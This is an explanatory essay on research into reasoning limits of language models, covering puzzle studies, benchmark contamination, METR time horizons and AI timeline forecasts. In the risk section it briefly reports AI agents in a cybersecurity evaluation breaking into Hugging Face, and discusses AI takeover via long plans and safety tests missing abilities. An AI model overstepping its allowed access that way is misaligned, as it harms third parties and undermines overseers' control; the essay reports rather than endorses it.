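# What Keivan Alizadeh's research on reasoning limits implies for AI forecasting and risk

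## What the Apple researchers tested, and what the puzzle results show

Keivan Alizadeh is a machine-learning researcher at Apple and a co-author of two papers on the limits of reasoning in language models. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tests models on school maths questions rewritten from templates. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tests them on puzzles of adjustable size. Alizadeh is second of six authors on the first paper and third of six on the second, according to a publication list kept by a colleague, Iman Mirzadeh. The papers bear on how soon AI might match people at demanding work, how far to trust benchmark scores, and whether the text a model writes while working on a problem shows how it reaches its answer. Alizadeh seems to have made no public statement about AI timelines or AI risk, so the forecasts and warnings based on this research come from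 other people.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using everything written so far to calculate probabilities for the next token. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, and such models did better than their predecessors on maths and coding tests. The Apple team wanted to know whether the extra text gives models a general ability to solve problems or something narrower.

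### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues argue that maths tests could not settle this, because the questions may be in the training data and nobody can raise their difficulty by a known amount. They instead use four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the size N grows.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never a larger disk onto a smaller | 2^N − 1 |
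| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a line with one empty cell, sliding or jumping forward only | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Roughly in line with N; 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks from two stacks into one interleaved stack | Roughly in line with N |

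The main comparison pairs each reasoning model with an ordinary model built on the same base: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 against its V3. Each model had 25 attempts at every puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked each move. Solutions could be longer than necessary, but any illegal move counted as a failure.

The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, sometimes better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to around zero for both kinds, though somewhat later for the reasoning models. Giving both models in a pair the same total number of tokens did not remove this accuracy collapse. The collapse came at very different solution lengths in different games. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using extended reasoning, solved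 the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Two other results puzzled Shojaee and colleagues. As a game approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model's reasoning trace got shorter, even though most of the token budget was still unused. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Writing the solution algorithm into the prompt also hardly helped, although the researchers had expected carrying out a given procedure to take far less work than finding one. They suggest that current approaches may be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

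### The objections and the replies

The paper came out in June 2025, and critics responded within days. The authors later revised it and added an appendix, A.1, in which they reply to five criticisms.

One objection to the Hanoi results was that the longest solutions could not fit in the models' token budget. The original runs went up to 20 disks, as Sean Goedecke (2025) noted in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, and 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. Alex Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, estimated about ten tokens a move. At that rate, the 64,000-token budget fits a complete list of moves for 12 disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13 (about 82,000), regardless of the model's ability. Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12. They also replied that the collapse begins at seven or eight disks,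 far inside the budget, and that the first wrong move comes early, around move 40 of 255 at eight disks and typically within the first 100 or so of 1,023 at ten. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, reran the puzzle up to eight disks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models and saw the same collapse with no truncated answers, though they ran each case only once.

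The worst mistake in the original paper was in River Crossing, where it marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Accounts of this threshold differ by one ("N>6" in the heading of the authors' reply, six and up in Lawsen's comment), but a rule that Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) cite in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* confirms that it is six. Under that rule, a boat that holds k people, where k is two or three, can take at most 2k − 1 pairs across, so the limit for a boat of three is five pairs. A boat that holds four can take any number.

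In their reply, the Apple researchers do not quite admit this. They write that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" from six pairs on, and they drop those sizes. Their better point is that models mostly collapse already at three pairs, which is a solvable case. But that result may be specific to the models they chose. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times per setting, and it had little trouble with the two-seat boat, which by the rule above can only involve two or three pairs. It also solved 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. It struggled with four and especially five pairs in a three-seat boat, near the limit of what is solvable, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of pairs is evidently a poor measure of how hard this puzzle is.

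Some critics doubted that the models were attempting the long puzzles. Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and saw it state early in the trace that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", then search for shortcuts. In an independent rerun the same month, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much the same from nine disks up. Its output would include a note that the full list took too many tokens, then the correct algorithm, then a wrong list with no working. This would explain the shrinking traces without assuming a limit on reasoning. The Apple researchers do not address this objection in A.1, and the early first errors do not rule it out, since a list printed without working will also go wrong early. But the objection applies only to Tower of Hanoi. Solutions of 11 crossings or 24 checker moves are short enough to need no shortcut, and Goedecke concedes that the models fail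 at the other games at far shorter lengths.

In response to the ban on tools, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the 15-disk solution. Accuracy was very high and the answers took under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that models have probably memorised such programs from textbooks, and they compare the request to a student asking to use software for the integrals in an exam. That objection is fair but limited. They also ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out steps on its own could ever write complex code or coordinate tools, but models turned out not to need flawless execution by hand to do such work. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, AI agents have transformed software engineering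 since autumn 2025, with ordinary software around them to guide and check their output.

Goedecke argues that supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help because the solution is common in the models' training data and they already knew it. In response, the researchers repeated the test on Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again saw no real gain. They describe the task as pure execution, but the pseudocode they supplied for Checker Jumping is a backtracking search that tries each legal move, follows it up, and backs out of dead ends. A model that follows it still has to work through the dead ends to find the solution, so the second test is much weaker evidence than the researchers suggest in their reply.

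Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest sequence of moves, which is far harder to find than just any valid sequence. The prompt printed in the revised paper requires only "the sequence of moves".

### Small errors over many moves

The Hanoi collapse could happen even if the model understands the puzzle. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the other moves. One wrong move fails the attempt, so the chance of success with N disks is p raised to the power 2^N − 1.

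| Disks | Moves | p = 99.33% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | under 0.1% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would usually solve eight disks but almost never 12. With a tenth of that error rate, it would solve 12 disks two times out of three. The 99.33% column uses the per-move accuracy implied by R1's measured score of 18.2% at eight disks. At that accuracy, R1 would solve nine disks about 3% of the time, and nine disks is where Shojaee and colleagues place its collapse. A steady error rate is enough to produce a sudden drop in scores, because the task doubles in length with every disk.

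A single constant error rate cannot explain all the results, though. At R1's Hanoi rate, a model should solve an 11-move puzzle such as three-pair River Crossing 93% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes wrong there as early as move 4. The per-step error rate must differ greatly between games, because a simple rule determines the next Hanoi move, while each river crossing requires a choice that keeps the later crossings possible. A constant rate doesn't fit the results within Tower of Hanoi either, since the first error should then come at about the same move however many disks there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. With 25 attempts per size, chance alone would shift the average first error by about a fifth, so it is hard to attribute a halving to luck. The pattern could arise if the model had stopped working through the moves at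 12 disks, as the critics' reruns suggest.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated error by running R1 at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing at random among the likely ones. R1 still collapsed, and slightly sooner, at eight disks instead of nine. The difference was larger in Blocks World, where R1 solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles with random sampling and collapsed at that size without it. The researchers correctly conclude that sampling over long sequences is not the main cause. But the test doesn't rule out accumulated error, because a model whose most probable next move is wrong will make that mistake every time at temperature zero. If anything, the improvement with sampling suggests that at some steps the model's top choice was wrong and a less probable one was right.

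Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a version of the accumulation account that does without independence. Attention is the part of the network that weighs how much each earlier token matters for the next one. In their model it is slightly off at every token, the small errors add up along the text, and the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Two numbers describe a given model on a given task: a noise rate r, and a count q of the directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 their formula reduces to

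accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)),

where c is the length of the task. Accuracy stays near 100% for a while and then drops steeply. Set to match R1's score at eight disks, this curve gives practically 100% at five disks, against 81% under the constant rate, and it looks more like the collapse in the puzzle study than the simple power does.

Their evidence comes from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would be useless, and supplied a rule that determines every move. Accuracy collapsed much as it did in the Apple results and followed their curve, which they take as evidence that errors accumulated rather than that reasoning failed. They also report that the formula with independent errors does not fit their data well, so the percentages in the table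 are a rough guide to how quickly accuracy falls, not predictions. Their own formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It fitted again once the prompt imposed a fixed method, and they suspect that the model had been switching methods as the numbers got longer. A curve with two free parameters can fit well for more than one reason, but the Hanoi result shows that accuracy can collapse even when the prompt supplies a rule for every move.

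### What newer models do

In *LEAD*, a later paper with an Apple affiliation, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed where some of the errors occur. They wrote the optimal strategy into the prompt and asked models for one move at a time, each in a fresh context, together with the resulting position. On Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% at every step up to 12 disks. Asking several times and taking the most common answer corrects errors like these. Pushkin and Abbé credit this breakthrough to Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, whose 2025 method combined small isolated steps with voting and completed a million-step task without a mistake.

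In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most steps were almost free of error, but a few went wrong more than half the time. This happened to o4-mini from 12 checkers a side and to GPT-5.2 at 15. Voting doesn't help on those steps because most of the answers are wrong. On its worst steps, o4-mini mostly drops one red checker from a long row of identical red checkers, and GPT-5.2 adds a blue one. The Apple researchers asked for the moves without the board positions, so the failures in their study may have a different cause.

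A model working in isolated steps also cannot recover from an error, and a little context helps a great deal. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started at that step, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. LEAD uses this context. Where repeated answers disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time from overlapping starting points, and a vote among the predictions decides each move. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers a side (195 moves), where voting on single steps had solved none, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% at 17 a side (323 moves). In the puzzle study, R1 had collapsed at four a side (24 moves), though without the strategy or the surrounding system. LEAD uses many tokens, about seven million for one o4-mini solution at size 13.

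Splitting up the work does not help by itself. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi in short stages, and it still failed from about eight disks upward. Su and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time in a simulated puzzle that reported the position after every move. The models fell into loops, and their performance collapsed sooner than when they wrote the whole solution at once. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy at every step, which may well explain why their results differed.

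The next generation of models still collapsed when working unaided. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. They report that performance dropped abruptly past a threshold that varied by task, and that longer reasoning did not reliably help. They also argue that a model using a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. This inference is weak because their own paper includes a formula that raises per-step accuracy to the power of the number of steps, which gives a sharp collapse even for a model that follows the right algorithm with rare errors.

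All the models in that study predate GPT-5.5. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the Apple results were wrong, that they came from a training quirk in models now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue". (Apple did not make its researchers available to the magazine.) In the same article, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University instead interprets the results as evidence of an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model's training lets it follow. In his view, newer models have extended this limit unevenly, mostly without learning the underlying algorithms. Running the puzzles at much larger sizes would help to distinguish between these explanations. Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results, but the research literature seems to contain no run of the Apple puzzles on GPT-5.5 or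 anything later.

The closest measurement is *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), in which agents play visual puzzles on a computer. Performance across ten general-purpose agents fell as the puzzles required more steps. In a game of removing bolts, no attempt cleared more than four of the eight hard levels, while a human player finished all eight. Yet GPT-6 Astra solved a nut-sorting puzzle with 65 changes to the stacks, while the human needed 431 changes and 17 restarts. The nut-sorting game requires careful tracking of a visible position, much as Tower of Hanoi does. In the bolt game, moves that look like progress can use up space needed later. Both games require agents to read a screen as well as solve the puzzle, so Bubeck's statement remains untested.

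## Whether the findings lengthen timelines or lower near-term risk

Neither Apple paper gives a timeline, meaning a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. The puzzle study comes closest when it suggests that current methods may face "fundamental barriers", and *GSM-Symbolic* states in an appendix that more training data will not improve models' reasoning. To derive a timeline from these claims, a forecaster also needs a view on how much reasoning that level of capability requires.

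### From a limit on reasoning to a later date

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2024, connects limits on reasoning to AI timelines. It defines general reasoning as the ability to think carefully and precisely, step by step, in novel situations. If large language models (LLMs) lack this ability, and if neither making them perhaps a hundred times larger nor adding tools and surrounding software can make up for it, then dangerous AI is at least one significant breakthrough away, and extending current trends will not predict when it arrives. The author had in mind Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought that AI might do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. His extrapolation becomes much more plausible if scale or tools can make up for the missing ability.

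The Apple results are mainly evidence about whether the limit exists. Models in the puzzle study could not use tools, so the study did not test whether tools would get around the limit. The reruns with outside help suggest that tools often do.

In 2024, the essay's author gave a 75% chance that models would keep improving, as they grew, at Blocks World and at ARC, a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy. The author gave a 60% chance that the next generation, helped by a simple program, would reach the 85% score needed for the ARC prize. The most important estimate for timelines was a 65% chance that the current architecture, with tools, would improve enough to do original AI research. The author called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have bet on either side at those odds.

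Four months later, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better at Blocks World, including versions with disguised wording that had defeated earlier models. Reviewing the essay after 18 months, the author still thought that timelines depend on whether models can reason generally, but said that essentially all the most compelling sceptical evidence no longer held by the end of those four months. Gemini 3 Deep Think had also passed 85% on the original ARC puzzles. In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, which introduces the series that the essay began, the author sees no architectural barrier and gives an 85% chance that models will contribute meaningfully to AI research and an 80% chance that they will do most cognitive tasks as well as most people. Both estimates assume that a shortage of data or computing power doesn't prevent this.

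### The sceptics and their critics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew the opposite conclusion in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, published within days of the puzzle study. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. In his view, the Apple results show that reasoning models have not overcome this problem, though they were supposed to. Herbert Simon solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, yet Claude could hardly manage eight disks, and supplying the algorithm made no difference. Marcus concluded that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, "seem truly remote".

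Marcus concedes that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. But people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and Marcus wants an AGI to combine that reliability with human adaptability. Mirzadeh, one of the study's lead authors, told Marcus that the team's complaint was that the process visible in the models' reasoning is "not logical and intelligent", and that the team was not holding models to a standard it doesn't apply to humans.

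Colin Fraser, another sceptic, argues without relying on a definition of AGI that anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the Tower of Hanoi. The models were given the steps and did not solve it, so he concludes that they cannot reliably do so. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes this as a great and clean version of the case against the models. If Fraser is right, it matters a great deal for timelines, because an AI would have to get through long sequences of steps to replace a researcher.

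The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, replied that a person with a few hours would fail at the larger puzzles too, and would make mistakes on those that fit in the token budget. This is a good answer to the claim that failure at Hanoi rules out general intelligence, since generally intelligent people fail at it too. Marcus insists on machine-like reliability, which one would want from an AGI, but a forecaster predicting when AI can do a researcher's job only needs it to be about as reliable as researchers. Greenblatt also bet that o3 or o4-mini would solve most of the puzzles that fit in the budget, but this now looks doubtful because Utsho and colleagues found that newer models still collapsed when working unaided.

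Mowshowitz objects to the last step of Fraser's argument. A model that does not do something on one test may still be able to do it, and how strongly the failure counts as evidence depends on conditions such as whether the test allowed enough tokens. Whether a model can "reliably carry out a sequence of steps" also depends on how long the sequence is. A model with a small, steady error rate can usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks but almost never with 12. Fraser has found a real weakness, but it is a matter of degree and can vary between models.

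A limit found in puzzles delays AI only if it also holds back the work that people expect AI to do, and if researchers fail to remove it. The Apple papers establish neither condition. They test toy problems at one point in time, and they do not explain why the same failure should stop a coding agent that can run and check its own programs. The remark in *GSM-Symbolic* about training data gives some reason to expect the limit to last, but it does not obviously apply to reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models, or to tool use.

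### Longer tasks and real work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures something close to what Fraser and Greenblatt disagree about. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

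*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same model that collapsed at eight disks in the puzzle study, at about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the researchers attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability.

Reliability would have this effect because errors compound over the steps of a task. If each step fails independently with a small probability e, an agent has an even chance of completing about 0.69/e steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can handle, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially without any new kind of reasoning. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, AI researchers cited in the timeline-crux essay, made a similar point in 2024. An agent with a 5% failure rate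 per step will fail a 15-step task more often than not, and they thought further scaling could fix this. The same arithmetic also gives Marcus some support. An agent that must succeed 99% of the time can handle tasks only about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time, so a 12-hour horizon would shrink to about ten minutes.

Time horizons have grown faster since the first paper. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 was soon measured at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*,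 called her forecasts much too conservative less than two months after making them. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were long enough to test it. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its tasks.

Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30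 minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The models of 2025 and 2026 are well past that easier early stretch.

METR's tasks are tidy and a program can check the answers, which is not true of most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when it scored the work as a whole instead of by algorithm. The human times also come from people with little background on the task, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do what an experienced professional does in a working day.

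The sceptics' best evidence now comes from tasks whose results are hard to check. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. None of the evaluations that models designed for METR staff were useful to them, although the staff rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models may lag on such tasks because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. If so, this limit differs from the one in Apple's paper, which tested models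 on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle whose solutions are very easy to check.

Companies' figures on their own use of AI also show a gap. OpenAI published such data in November 2026 in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. From benchmark scores, Naam reconstructs a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which is about 12 minutes. Comparing model for model reduces the gap to 33 times, which is still very large.

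An 80% threshold is sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. If more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible, no agent will reach 80%, however short the tasks are. Naam discusses this objection, but it is still a reason to put more weight on the size of the gap at 50%. Even so, Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. Unreliability still limits what AI can do on its own, as the Apple researchers would expect, but it has not stopped the rapid gains.

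### What has moved the forecasters

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has recently shortened its timelines. In August 2026 its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, put a 50% chance on a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. The term roughly means an AI system that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that by November all the group's forecasters thought such a system was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

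The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

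No forecaster seems to have cited either Apple paper as a reason for moving a date earlier or later. They cite measured horizons and the pace of research inside the companies. Forecasts based on horizons already account for unreliable reasoning, because an agent that goes wrong halfway through a long task fails it, and the failure shortens its measured horizon. The Apple results would justify a later date if they gave a reason to expect the trend in horizons to stop, but so far they have not.

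### Why unreliable AI is not safe AI

Even if the sceptics are right about timelines, that does not mean AI poses little risk in the meantime. The inference from later timelines to lower risk is strongest for one kind of danger, an AI that takes power by carrying out a long plan by itself. It is hard to picture an AI staging a coup if it cannot schedule a meeting, as the timeline-crux essay points out. If such systems arrive later, there will also be more time to work on making them safe. Lifland and colleagues, who expect them soon, want an industry-wide pause to gain that time.

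Unreliability, however, raises the risk of accidents. Marcus would not entrust global infrastructure to a system that cannot do arithmetic, and doubts that anyone will achieve safety without reliability. The sharp collapse in the puzzle study adds to the danger, because a model that handles four disks perfectly may convince its users that it has learned a general solution, and then fail at eight. Anyone who tests a system on short tasks and deploys it on long ones runs the same risk.

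Misuse does not require a reliable system either. One wrong move ruins an attempt at the Tower of Hanoi, but in many harmful projects people can discard failures and try again. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts are not independent. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 failed about a third every time and succeeded at another third every time, so repetition would have helped only with the rest. But a person who checks the output and takes over the steps where the model always fails can get further than the model's score suggests. Agents can also do harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

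Low scores can also mislead people who test for dangerous abilities. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't get it to show all it can do. Before its main tests, METR tries out the surrounding software on a separate set of tasks and fixes spurious failures, and afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens. In the puzzle study, models that failed to list the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi could write a short program that printed them, so a safety test with the same ban on tools would have missed an ability available to any user. Mowshowitz's distinction between what a model cannot do and what it merely did not do matters more here than in the debate about reasoning, because a safety case needs evidence of inability, which a failed test often doesn't provide.

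Such evidence may also go out of date quickly. Cutting the per-step error rate tenfold can turn almost certain failure on a long task into success two times out of three, and an evaluator who had seen only the failures would have little warning.

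## Whether contaminated benchmarks overstate what models can do

A test can also make a model look better than it is. Language models learn from text on the web, where popular benchmarks soon appear along with their answers. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, so its score no longer shows how it would do on new questions. Fodor (2025) adds in *Line Goes Up?* that a model can gain from this exposure without memorising any answers, by learning patterns that the questions share. He cites a science test on which GPT-4 got 65% of public physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones.

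A model can also be fragile, meaning that it fails when someone rewords a question or adds an irrelevant detail, even if neither version was in its training data. Contamination and fragility can both make a model score lower on a modified test than on the original, so the drop alone does not show which is responsible. The score may also drop because the new questions are harder or because the original score was lucky.

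### School maths with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built new tests from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths questions that need only the four basic operations. They turned 100 of its test questions, picked at random, into templates whose names and numbers can vary as long as the answer still makes sense. They made 50 versions of each template, which gave them 50 new tests of 100 questions. They ran these tests on 25 models, of which 21 were open models with at most 27 billion parameters and four were from OpenAI. Every prompt included eight worked examples.

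Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores on 50 versions of the test were more than 12 points apart, although the versions differed only in names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the model's scores on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. The researchers suggest contamination as one explanation. Scores fell further when they changed the numbers than when they changed only the names. Contamination could explain this, because a memorised answer is still right when only the names change, but so could arithmetic mistakes.

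The team also made harder versions with extra clauses, and a set called GSM-NoOp, which adds a statement to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

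| Model | GSM8K, full test | The 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant detail (NoOp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 83.7% | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 94.9% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o's score of 95% did not fall when the names and numbers in the questions were changed, so there is no sign that memorised answers had inflated it. But adding irrelevant details to the questions lowered the score by 32 points. Contamination can't explain that drop, because GPT-4o had done just as well on new questions without those details.

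### Whether the drop on new versions is real

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that chance could explain most of the drops between the original questions and the new versions. Phi-3-mini got 85 of the 100 original questions right, a score with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100), or about 3.6 points, and its average on the new versions was only 4.3 points lower, at 80.7%. By their test, 21 of the 25 models show no significant difference, three do worse on the new versions and one does better. The variation between the 50 tests is also unsurprising, since chance alone would make the score of a model that averages 80.7% vary by about 3.9 points from test to test, and Phi-3-mini's varied by 2.9.

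Two of those four significant differences may come from a mistake in the Apple paper. Its results table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, with the same spread, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The table has the same duplication for Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version. Somebody probably copied figures from one row to another, so the largest drop in the table and the only significant gain are both doubtful.

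In a revised version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a model that truly understands a question should get every renamed version right, so they reject treating each answer as a matter of chance. Their own significance test compares the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact. They concede that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, and they leave readers to choose which assumptions to accept. Ivanova and colleagues have the better argument, because Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves found that scores shift even when only the names change. The original wording is one more choice of names, so a model can be lucky on it too.

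There is still some evidence of a real drop. When Ivanova and colleagues tested the largest model from each of seven families together, the drop was just significant (p = 0.047). With the smallest models, it was not quite significant (p = 0.078). In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and compared each question with its own variants, a method that can detect smaller effects. They found significant changes in eight models, but in five of those the effect disappeared under all four other prompt formats they tried.

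They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. In the template the Apple paper prints as its example, the original question has 62 toys, but the new versions have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that the larger numbers in that template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone, but Llama3-8b's by less than one.

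The Apple team replies that models rarely make mistakes with numbers of this size. By their count, Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. On questions with four calculations, that difference would lower its score by about two points, but its score fell by eight. Contamination may well have added a few points to some of these models' scores, but the study doesn't show how many.

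### Irrelevant details

The statistical objection doesn't refute the NoOp results. Phi-3-mini's fall from 85% to 18% is almost 19 standard errors, and Ivanova and colleagues agree that every model did significantly worse.

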